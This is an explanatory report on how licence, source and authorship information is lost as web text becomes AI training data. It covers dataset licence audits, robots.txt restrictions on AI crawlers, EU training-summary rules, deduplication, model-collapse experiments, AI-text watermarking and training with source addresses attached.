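| Site and auditors disagree, among datasets with a licence listed | 33% | 54% | 14% |

Some of the missing licences may never have existed, since the auditors couldn't find them either. The second row leaves those out, so it better measures how often a site failed to pass on a licence. The last row is the better measure of wrong licences, and only Hugging Face exceeds 50% on it.

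Even there, most of the disagreements were about datasets for which the auditors had found no data licence. The most serious mistake for a company is to treat restricted data as free for commercial use. Hugging Face's labels could have led a company to make that mistake with 122 datasets, about 7% of the total. Mahari and colleagues think people who fill in these labels often mistake the licence on a dataset's code for the licence on its data.

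The count also depends on the auditors' decision to treat OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms made up 12.3% of all the licences recorded. But they are a contract, and Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that it may not bind people who never used OpenAI's service.

### Why a wrong licence is not a measure of model quality

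MIT News reported that lost records can damage a model's performance, for instance if a developer trains on a miscategorised dataset that was meant for another task. That is plausible, but the auditors compared records with other records and did not train any models. Correcting a label on a web page doesn't change a word of the dataset, so a model trained on the same text would turn out the same. (Putting source addresses into the training text is a separate experiment, which a later section covers.)

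Licences could still affect quality by changing which datasets a careful developer uses. The non-commercial and academic datasets in the audit covered an average of 3.4 types of task each, compared with 1.7 for the commercial ones, and were much more likely to contain AI-generated text. A company that avoided them would have a narrower selection. To find out whether this makes a model worse, someone would have to train one model with those datasets and one without them, then compare the two.

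### From a Wikipedia article to an app

Mahari and colleagues give SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as a typical example of how people build on existing text. Its creators took paragraphs from 539 Wikipedia articles and paid online workers to write over 100,000 questions about them. One paragraph about rain and snow led to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the answer "Gravity".

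The table follows that question further. Everything after the second row is invented, but the audits found losses of each kind.

| Step | Licence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers write the Wikipedia article | Share-alike | The page history lists the editors |
| Researchers turn it into a dataset | Share-alike | The dataset names its creators and the article, which leads to the editors |
| Someone merges 200 datasets and puts an MIT Licence on the code | Share-alike, but only in the original dataset's documentation | A paper cites the 200 datasets but not Wikipedia |
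| Someone else uploads the collection to Hugging Face and labels it "MIT" | MIT, a software licence with few conditions | Only the collection's name |
| A company trains a model on the collection | The company's own choice, such as Apache 2.0 | The collection's name, or nothing |
| A developer builds an app with the model | The developer's own choice | The model's name, or nothing |

Merging the datasets removes the credit to Wikipedia's editors, and the next step removes the share-alike licence. A developer who looks only at the Hugging Face page would see no sign of the credit or the licence.

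Tracing a licence label back to its origin is not always enough, because the original label may be wrong. Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library, yet it circulated under an MIT licence label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, and connects it to the lawsuit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The court had earlier ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not.

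### What later audits found

Jewitt and colleagues traced licences through 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset, a model trained on it and an app that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label and appears in 1,656 apps. Of the 21 training datasets it lists, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

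Among chains with a licence at every step, share-alike terms reached the app in only 4.7% of cases, while permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 did so in 95.1%. Many developers would have chosen MIT or Apache for their own work anyway, so a matching label doesn't show that they checked the dataset's licence. A missing share-alike label isn't necessarily a breach, because it remains unclear whether the law treats a trained model as an adaptation of its training data.

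Many of the chains also share the same datasets. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a licence came from a dataset without one. Settling the rights to a few popular datasets would therefore fix a large share of the problem, at least for future models. Withdrawing a dataset does little about models already trained on it. According to Wührl and colleagues, BookCorpus, the collection of copyrighted novels used to train Google's BERT, was no longer in distribution by 2021. In the 2026 audit, 1,695 apps still traced back to it.

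Even a correctly labelled dataset may not comply with its licence. The MIT Licence, for example, lets people do almost anything with a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of apps on GitHub. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice, but that figure probably comes from only a couple of dozen datasets.

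Licensing doesn't seem to have improved much since 2023. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence. The figure in the original audit was 69%, but it covered only popular fine-tuning datasets, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Tools and standards for better documentation already exist. The Data Provenance Initiative released a tool that summarises the sources, creators and licences in a selection of datasets, and its own research cut the share with no known licence to about 31%. Two industry standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe a whole chain from dataset to app, but no tool fills in the details automatically. Hugging Face has a field for listing a model's training datasets, but it is filled in for only 7.1% of models. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025) proposes using AI to trace datasets to their origins,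 arguing that tracing every one is too much work for people.

### Websites that restrict AI crawlers

The Initiative's next study, *Consent in Crisis* by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains used in three large pretraining datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all of which come from Common Crawl. It used archived pages from January 2016 to April 2024 to track each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that sets out which pages crawlers may visit. The file has no legal force of its own, but the major search engines follow it.

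Restrictions rose quickly after OpenAI and Google announced ways to opt out of AI training in 2023. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one of the AI organisations in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted 45–55% of all the text, though most crawlers don't read them.

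A site that blocked only one company counted as restricted, so these figures overstate what any single developer would lose. On the largest sites in C4, rules against OpenAI covered 25.9% of the text, and rules against Meta only 4.1%. Website owners may not have known the names of the other companies' crawlers. About 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, but didn't block its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

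These numbers are now more than two years old. The study measured how much a new crawl would lose if it obeyed every rule, not how much text anyone had removed from existing datasets. C4 contains pages collected in April 2019, and a rule that a site adds in 2024 doesn't affect those copies.

### Why the rule stays behind when text moves

A robots.txt file applies to one site. Before a crawler visits a page, it requests the file from that site and looks for instructions addressed to it. The *Millbrook Courier* could block OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, with two lines:

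`User-agent: GPTBot`
`Disallow: /`

If a blogger then pastes the *Courier*'s article into a post, GPTBot will check the blog's robots.txt file instead. Unless the blog has a similar rule, the crawler can collect the whole article without breaking either site's rules. Filtering by origin would also miss the copy, because the text now has the blog's address. OpenAI could identify the copy by comparing it with the original, but its crawler would first have to fetch the original, which the *Courier* has disallowed.

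The text could also reach OpenAI through Common Crawl, whose crawler has a different name. Longpre and colleagues report that some sites now block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive to stop AI companies from downloading the copies. This also shuts out researchers, who have reportedly cited Common Crawl in more than 10,000 articles.

Copyright, by contrast, still covers the article on the blog, even if the *Courier*'s name and copyright notice have disappeared. The newspaper could ask the blogger to take the article down, or sue, but it would have to find the copy first. It would then have to find out whether an AI company had trained on it.

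### What AI companies must now disclose

The European Union has started to require some of that information. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

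Enforcement began a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies have responded, at least on paper. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, up from the 39 that the Dublin research group had found in early August. It grades them for transparency and usefulness:

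| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but couldn't find one for. Some of these models may not need their own summary. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could be within the rules if Sol is built on Luna.

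The summaries got low grades for usefulness because a publisher can do little with most of them. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't give the version, which the *Courier* would need to search the right crawl for its own pages. Some providers, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, and without a name the newspaper can't write a robots.txt rule that blocks only that company.

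Anyone who adapts an existing model has even less to disclose. According to Pinsent Masons, they need only describe the data they added and cite the original model. If the original model has no summary, the citation won't lead readers to a description of its training data.

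## Filtering web text of unknown origin, and the model-collapse experiments

Ai2, an American non-profit research institute, has documented how it turned a web crawl into training text for its Olmo 3 models. Its software stores each page's web address and crawl date with the text, but drops the links and many authors' names and publication dates. It doesn't record whether a person or an AI wrote the page.

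Language models got steadily worse in experiments that replaced their original training text with AI-generated text round after round. They did much better when researchers kept the original text and added AI-generated text to it. But developers can control that mix only if they know which text is AI-generated.

### From web crawl to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how Ai2 took 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, and cut 252.6 billion pages to 9.7 billion.

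| Step | What the software does | Pages left | Provenance that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Takes the main text out of each page's HTML | 252.6 billion | Where links lead, and any author or date that appears only in the code |
| Filtering | Removes addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that are too short, too long, repetitive or not in English | 38.8 billion | Nothing more from the remaining pages |
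| Exact duplicates | Keeps one copy of each identical text | 12.8 billion | The other copies' addresses |
| Near-duplicates | Keeps the most recently crawled copy | 9.8 billion | The other copies' addresses |
| Repeated passages | Cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across pages, leaving at least one copy | 9.7 billion | Any credit inside a passage it cuts |
| Sorting | Divides pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality | 9.7 billion | Nothing more |

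Ai2 then trained on about 3.15 billion of these pages, and repeated some of the highest-rated ones.

A Hugging Face preview of one copy of this data shows that each record has fields for the web address and the crawl date, but none for an author. One blog post still includes the words "Posted May 3, 2022" because they were part of the page's visible text.

Other datasets lose similar information. The software behind *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also deletes any web address printed in the text, so if a blogger had credited the *Courier* by typing out its address, that credit would be lost too. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its process with those behind four well-known web datasets (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC). Only the *CORTEX* process extracted metadata such as the publication date.

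The quality scores could also affect how much AI text gets through the filter. Ai2 trained its scoring model on examples of good text that included OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-generated conversations, and WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The model may therefore favour pages that sound like a chatbot, though this is an inference from the examples rather than a measured effect.

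### Which copy of an article stays

Developers often find near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, explain the version they used for FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The software splits each page into overlapping five-word sequences, then uses 112 hash functions to reduce them to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If s is the share of their distinct sequences that appears in both pages, then:

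P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two pages that share 90% of their sequences are almost certain to count as duplicates. The chance falls to about 77% for pages that share 75% of their sequences, and to 5% for pages that share half. A copy of the *Courier*'s article with a new headline would therefore match the original, while a blogger's reworded version would stay in the dataset as a separate page.

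When pages match, which one is kept has little to do with who published first. If Common Crawl visited an aggregator's copy a week after the *Courier*'s page, Ai2's rule would keep the aggregator's address and discard the newspaper's. FineWeb keeps one copy at random. CORTEX, which removes only exact duplicates, keeps the first copy in file order.

FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so the same article can appear in several crawls. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In a 2013 crawl, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Good articles get copied and stay online for years, so strict deduplication can remove them disproportionately.

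### How repeated sampling loses rare text

Suppose a collection has 100 articles, two of them about lead in drinking water. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new articles, choosing each topic at random. The chance that none is about lead is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If that happens and the next model trains only on the new articles, it can't write about lead, and neither can any model after it. The topic might instead grow to three or four articles by chance, but it could still disappear in any later round. Its chance of having disappeared is about 28% after two rounds, 53% after five and 70% after ten. A topic with 50 articles is very unlikely to disappear that quickly. In this example, model collapse starts with the rare material, even though every model learns the proportions correctly.

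The idea became widely known through a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews two of its tests as they appeared in a 2023 version. In one, Shumailov and colleagues used a bell curve instead of a language model. They fitted a curve to some data, drew new data from the curve, fitted another curve to that, and so on. They proved that the expected error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that rare values do vanish in this test, but that the error grows because the average drifts further and further from its true value, not because rare values are lost.

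In the other test, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on text from Wikipedia, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later versions also produced text that the original never would have, which the researchers counted as collapse.

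These models were clearly worse, but not useless. The test also provides little evidence about the effect of small amounts of AI text, because every version after the first trained only on AI text.

### Adding AI text to the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to all the earlier stories. They trained each new model from scratch.

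When the researchers replaced the training stories with AI-written ones each round, every type of model got worse at predicting the original kind of story. By the eighth round, one model was writing about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the AI stories to the old ones instead, the models did as well as the first one or slightly better. Dataset size explains only part of the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a larger set of AI stories each round, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

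But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was not human writing. Accumulation also worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear models, which are much simpler than language models. When new data replaces old, each round adds the same amount of error. When data accumulates, round i adds only about 1/i² of that amount, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. The table applies these rules, with the first model's error set to 1, and adds a comparison in which every new batch is real.

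| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest batch of AI data | 10 | 100 |
| Only AI data, but one batch more each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and every AI batch so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Real data only, with a new batch each round | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Much of the later dispute arises because people compare different rows. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the share of AI data shrinks towards zero. It compares mixed data with the same amount of real data, and on that test the third row does badly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing, and in the third row it doesn't. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment with AI-generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then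 levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the same graph, did not.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved statistical models, but that others can still collapse severely, even under the more lenient definition of collapse.

### Which experiment resembles real training

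Developers keep their old data when they train new models. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion. Ai2's data includes pages that Common Crawl collected in 2013. Replacing all the data each time is therefore a poor approximation of how companies train on web text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' version is closer to real practice, but it adds no new human writing after the first round, and real developers also filter what they collect. The setup in *ForTIFAI* (2025) is meant to be more realistic. The dataset grows every round and gains some fresh real data, while AI data makes up a rising share. The researchers count how many rounds pass before performance drops below a set level. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers models that learn from the output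 of several earlier models, as they would on a web full of text from competing chatbots.

According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on AI-generated data, and can appear within a few rounds of training when too little new real data is added. A complete breakdown looks unlikely as long as developers keep their older text. Losing rare material is a more credible risk. Schaeffer and colleagues take it seriously too, although they think the overall danger is exaggerated. A model could keep scoring well on common subjects while losing information about rarer ones, such as water quality in small towns.

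### Detectors and crawl dates

All of these experiments label the data perfectly, because the researchers generated the AI part themselves. A developer working from a crawl has no such label. An address helps with sites known to publish only AI text, but many sites mix human and AI writing, and a blogger may use a chatbot for one post and not the next. (Missing licences are a separate problem, since a licence doesn't reveal how someone wrote the text.)

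When a page's origin is unknown, a developer who wants only human writing can filter by an AI-text detector, the crawl date or a watermark instead. The table shows how each method would probably treat four invented pages. The date rule drops everything crawled after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Page | AI-text detector | Date rule | Claude watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's blog post from 2015, crawled again in 2024 | Usually keeps it | Drops it | Keeps it |
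| The *Courier*'s report, written by hand in 2026 | Usually keeps it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| The same report, translated by Claude | May drop it | Drops it | Drops it |
| Chatbot spam from 2024 | May drop it | Drops it | Keeps it |

Detectors such as Pangram look for habits of AI writing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of chatbots' frequent use of the word "quietly". A person who writes that way can set off a false alarm, and the harm from false alarms depends on how much AI text is in the material being checked.

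Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the detector and the kind of text. A filter using this detector on a million pages, 30% of them written by AI, would remove 270,000 AI pages and 35,000 human ones, reducing the AI share to about 4%. In an older crawl of the same size with only 1% AI text, it would remove 9,000 AI pages and 49,500 human ones. If the human pages it removed were in unusual styles, the filter would cause some of the loss of variety that the developer was trying to prevent.

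A crawl date sets only the latest date that a page's text could have been written. A page that Common Crawl saved in 2015 can't contain ChatGPT's writing, though it might contain older machine-generated spam. A page saved in 2024 could have been written that year or long before. One record in the Hugging Face preview, from an October 2024 crawl, describes "new bodies" that will control health spending in England. Those bodies took over in 2013.

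Ai2's rule for near-duplicates makes this worse, because it keeps the copy with the latest date. The software could instead save the earliest date from each group of matching pages before it deletes the extra copies, which would identify much more text as older than ChatGPT. Even then, a developer who relied only on dates would have no text about anything that happened after 2022.

### Claude's text watermark

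Developers could use a watermark to identify new AI text without guessing from its style. Anthropic announced one for Claude in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act, and uses it worldwide. It is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A language model often has several good candidates for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would work, and normally the choice is made with a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine the choice instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices in a text match those the key would have produced.

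In a much simplified version, every choice is between two equally good words. Someone without the key would match it half the time, and would match 20 choices in a row about one time in a million. If someone changed six of Claude's 20 words, about 17 would still match, counting lucky matches among the new words. An unmarked text would match at least 17 about 0.13% of the time. With only five choices, an unmarked text would match them all about 3% of the time, so short passages are hard to judge. In practice, editing does more damage because changing one word also alters the clue for the next few.

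Anthropic describes how the watermark holds up in different cases:

| Text | What happens to the watermark |
|---|---|
| A long passage written by Claude | Easier to detect as the passage gets longer |
| Claude's text after light editing | Probably survives in part |
| Claude's text after someone replaces every word | Gone |
| A person's text after Claude corrects the grammar | Perhaps too weak to detect |
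| A person's text that Claude translates | Present, because Claude chose every word |
| Facts and computer code | Sparse, because often only one word or symbol is right |

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with the watermark, from Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. On six of the older ones, the watermark may not work reliably if a developer changes the settings for how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic's two explanations give no error rates for detection, so outsiders can't tell how often detection would miss Claude's text or flag someone else's.

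The blogger John Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or meaning to hide clues about where its text came from. Anthropic replies that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, and never makes Claude pick a word it wouldn't otherwise have considered. This is a good but partial answer, since a random number would have decided the word anyway without the watermark. Anthropic also cites its own internal tests and a Google trial in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, but those ratings could miss a small loss of quality.

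Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, raises the more practical problem that the mark can appear on human writing that Claude has edited. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A developer who removed every marked page would therefore lose some human reporting, including the *Courier*'s article in translation.

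Few developers could run that filter now, because detection is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, along with some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Developers would also need a separate detector for each company's output, as with image watermarks. Detectors can't identify the text that Claude wrote before the watermark existed, which is already in the crawls.

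## Training language models with source addresses attached

Language models usually train on text alone, even when the developer has stored each page's web address. In metadata conditioning, the developer puts source information, such as the address, before each document during pretraining. Researchers have trained models on the same text with and without addresses, and these comparisons are the closest available measure of what a model loses when its training text has no sources. The models with addresses usually do slightly better. The main reason seems to be that addresses sort the text into groups. There is much less evidence that the models learn which sources to trust.

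### One document in two versions

Suppose a developer trains a model on the *Courier*'s report. In ordinary pretraining, the model gets only the article:

`Fourteen of the 60 drinking taps in Millbrook's schools gave water with more lead than the law allows.`

With metadata conditioning, the site's name comes first:

`URL: www.millbrookcourier.example`

`Fourteen of the 60 drinking taps in Millbrook's schools gave water with more lead than the law allows.`

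This follows the template that Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used. The model doesn't have to predict the address, only the words of the article. Training tries to reduce this number, called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(word | address, earlier words)

Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula without the address.

Gao and colleagues give the example of web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, which range from jokes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") to biographies. Suppose half the pages that start with "Tim" are from a joke site and continue with "doesn't", and half are from an encyclopedia and continue with "Cook". Without addresses, the model's best prediction is a 50% chance for each word, and each joke it trains on slightly raises the probability it gives "doesn't" in encyclopedia articles. If the pages come with their addresses,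 the model can learn separate probabilities for each site.

### The MeCo experiments

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document starts with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses only the document text so that the model also works without a domain name. The researchers tested models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 80 billion tokens and the others on 160 billion each.

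The table shows average scores for the 1.6-billion model on ten tests, mostly of general knowledge and common sense.

| Training method | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare text | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Bare text | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Addresses on 90% of the text, mixed in throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| Addresses on all the text, with no cooldown | 160 billion | 50.3 |

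MeCo, which trains a model with source addresses attached, got the same score as a longer run without addresses while using 33% less text.

The one-point gain was small and uneven. The score rose by 5.2 points on a test of science knowledge and fell by 1.6 on a test of social situations. The MeCo model was also no better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 for the standard model. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. But MeCo improved the average at all four model sizes and on three different web datasets, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

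An independent test had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a different dataset. They used full addresses and left them off a random 10% of the text, instead of the last 10% as in MeCo. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched one trained on 100 billion tokens of text without addresses. But when they tried MeCo's schedule, they got no gain. They suggest the different data, models or testing software might explain this. Addresses seem to help, but how much depends on training details that researchers don't yet understand well.

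The AI company StepFun used a similar method to train the 196-billion-parameter model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), putting metadata, including the source, before each training example. The model is about 24 times the size of the largest MeCo model. We can't tell from StepFun's use of the method how much it helps at that size. Measuring that would require a second model trained on the same text without the metadata.

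### Scrambled addresses

To find out what the model was using, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random code. Wikipedia's might become `7dsjuj3a-olp0` on every page. The codes still showed which pages came from the same site, but carried none of the information in the names themselves, such as "wiki" or ".org".

It worked just as well as the real name. The table compares it with other labels, again for the 1.6-billion model.

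| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Topic written by another AI model, such as "Technology leader biography" | 56.6 |

The topic labels did nearly as well, although they don't identify the site. The model therefore seems to benefit from having its text sorted into fairly specific groups, and sorting by source is only one way to do that. Domain endings such as "org" are probably too broad, because they group an encyclopedia with a local chess club.

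*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) also found that labels need to be specific. Labelling documents with an automatic three-level rating of educational value didn't help, but a rating about ten times finer raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.3. Full addresses raised it to 47.7. The site's name and the rest of the address each contributed to that gain, so a developer who keeps only the domain name may lose part of it.

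The researchers also put the same five meaningless symbols before nearly every document, and the score still rose to 47.1. The model's attention to the symbols differed between good and bad documents, which suggests it had learned on its own to use them to sort documents by quality. If so, a model can get part of the benefit without any metadata.

### How labels can hurt

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial text so that they would know exactly what each label revealed. They generated sequences of symbols from 32 grammars. Each grammar combined five sets of rules for building sequences, each chosen from two options (2⁵ = 32). A label could reveal one, three or all five of these choices, and half of the training sequences had a label.

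The researchers then gave each model the start of a new sequence, without a label, and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels were almost useless when given a five-symbol prompt. The gains on longer prompts were much smaller than this loss, and models trained with the most detailed labels never clearly did better than models trained without labels.

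To continue an unlabelled sequence, a model has to work out which grammar produced it and then apply that grammar:

P(next symbol | prompt) = Σ P(grammar | prompt) × P(next symbol | prompt, grammar)

A label in training gives the model information about the grammar, so it gets more practice at applying a known grammar but less at recognising one from a few symbols. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by trying to read the grammar from the models' internal activity. After five symbols, they did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five choices revealed. After 50 or 100 symbols, the gap between these models and the one trained without labels had largely disappeared.

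An example with two grammars and invented percentages shows how the same training can hurt when the prompt is short and help when it is long.

| | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the right grammar, short prompt | 80% | 50% |
| Probability given to the right grammar, long prompt | 98% | 98% |
| Chance of the right symbol under the right grammar | 90% | 95% |
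| Chance of the right symbol under the wrong grammar | 10% | 5% |
| **Overall chance of the right symbol, short prompt** | 74% | 50% |
| **Overall chance of the right symbol, long prompt** | 88% | 93% |

Real web text shows a milder version of this. In a replication by Fan and colleagues, addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when each prompt included five worked examples. With no examples, the score was 46.9 with addresses and 46.7 without, so addresses gave little benefit with short prompts but did no harm on average. The effect may be milder because a few English words reveal more about the kind of text than five symbols from an artificial grammar.

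### News from different countries

Addresses might also help a model track where a fact applies. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *MAPLE* with questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", whose correct answer differs by country. They trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news. Some models saw the address, country and continent before each article, and others saw only the article.

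The main test has 1,700 questions of this kind, each paired with two countries. The researchers ask the question once for each country and compare the probabilities the model gives the two answers. The model passes only if it gives the right answer the higher probability both times. A model that always gives the American answer the higher probability would fail, even though it would be right whenever the question was about the United States.

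All the models in the table were told the country in the prompt, so only their training differed.

| Model size | Trained without metadata | Trained with metadata | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

The benefit is small, and even the best model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. The prompts also used a kind of header that never appeared in training for the models without metadata. Some of their disadvantage may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from learning less about where facts apply.

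Mukherjee and colleagues say the gain increases with model size. The gain does increase in percentage points, but it falls from 29% to 13% of the score without metadata. The larger models' prompt was also worded differently and included an instruction to answer for the named country, "not a different country". With one training run per model and only two sizes, these results can't establish a trend.

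To see which part of the metadata mattered, the researchers trained additional 1-billion-parameter models with only some of it. They measured how well each model predicted news articles, not how often it switched answers. The address alone gave most of the benefit. Country or continent labels alone did worse, and adding them to the address changed little.

One reason is that about 43% of the addresses in the training data contained a country code, usually in the domain name. An address also identifies the newspaper, which a country label doesn't, so a model could learn that a particular ".com" site mostly covers Kenya.

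A source address could help a model interpret the *Courier*'s report that the water had more lead than the law allows. Legal limits differ between countries, and a local paper has no reason to name its country. A country code in the address would identify it. If a blogger in another country copied the sentence, the blog's address could lead the model to the wrong law.

Source addresses didn't make up for missing articles, though. When Mukherjee and colleagues left all the news from one continent out of the training data, the models got worse at predicting articles from that continent, with or without metadata.

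### Marking useful text among junk

The largest effect comes from an experiment that used no real addresses. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, which gave details such as a person's date of birth, university and employer. One-eighth of the training text, which they called the useful data, was about people who each appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths, the junk, was drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared.

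The junk text cut the amount that models stored about people in the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20, even though each person came up 100 times. When the researchers put a special symbol before every useful biography, the loss fell to a factor of two. When each person came up 300 times, the symbol eliminated the loss, which was threefold without it.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the symbol to writing "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. They argue that a model given real domain names would discover on its own which sites are worth learning from. Their symbol marked all of the useful text and none of the junk, but real websites are rarely so consistent, so this argument goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

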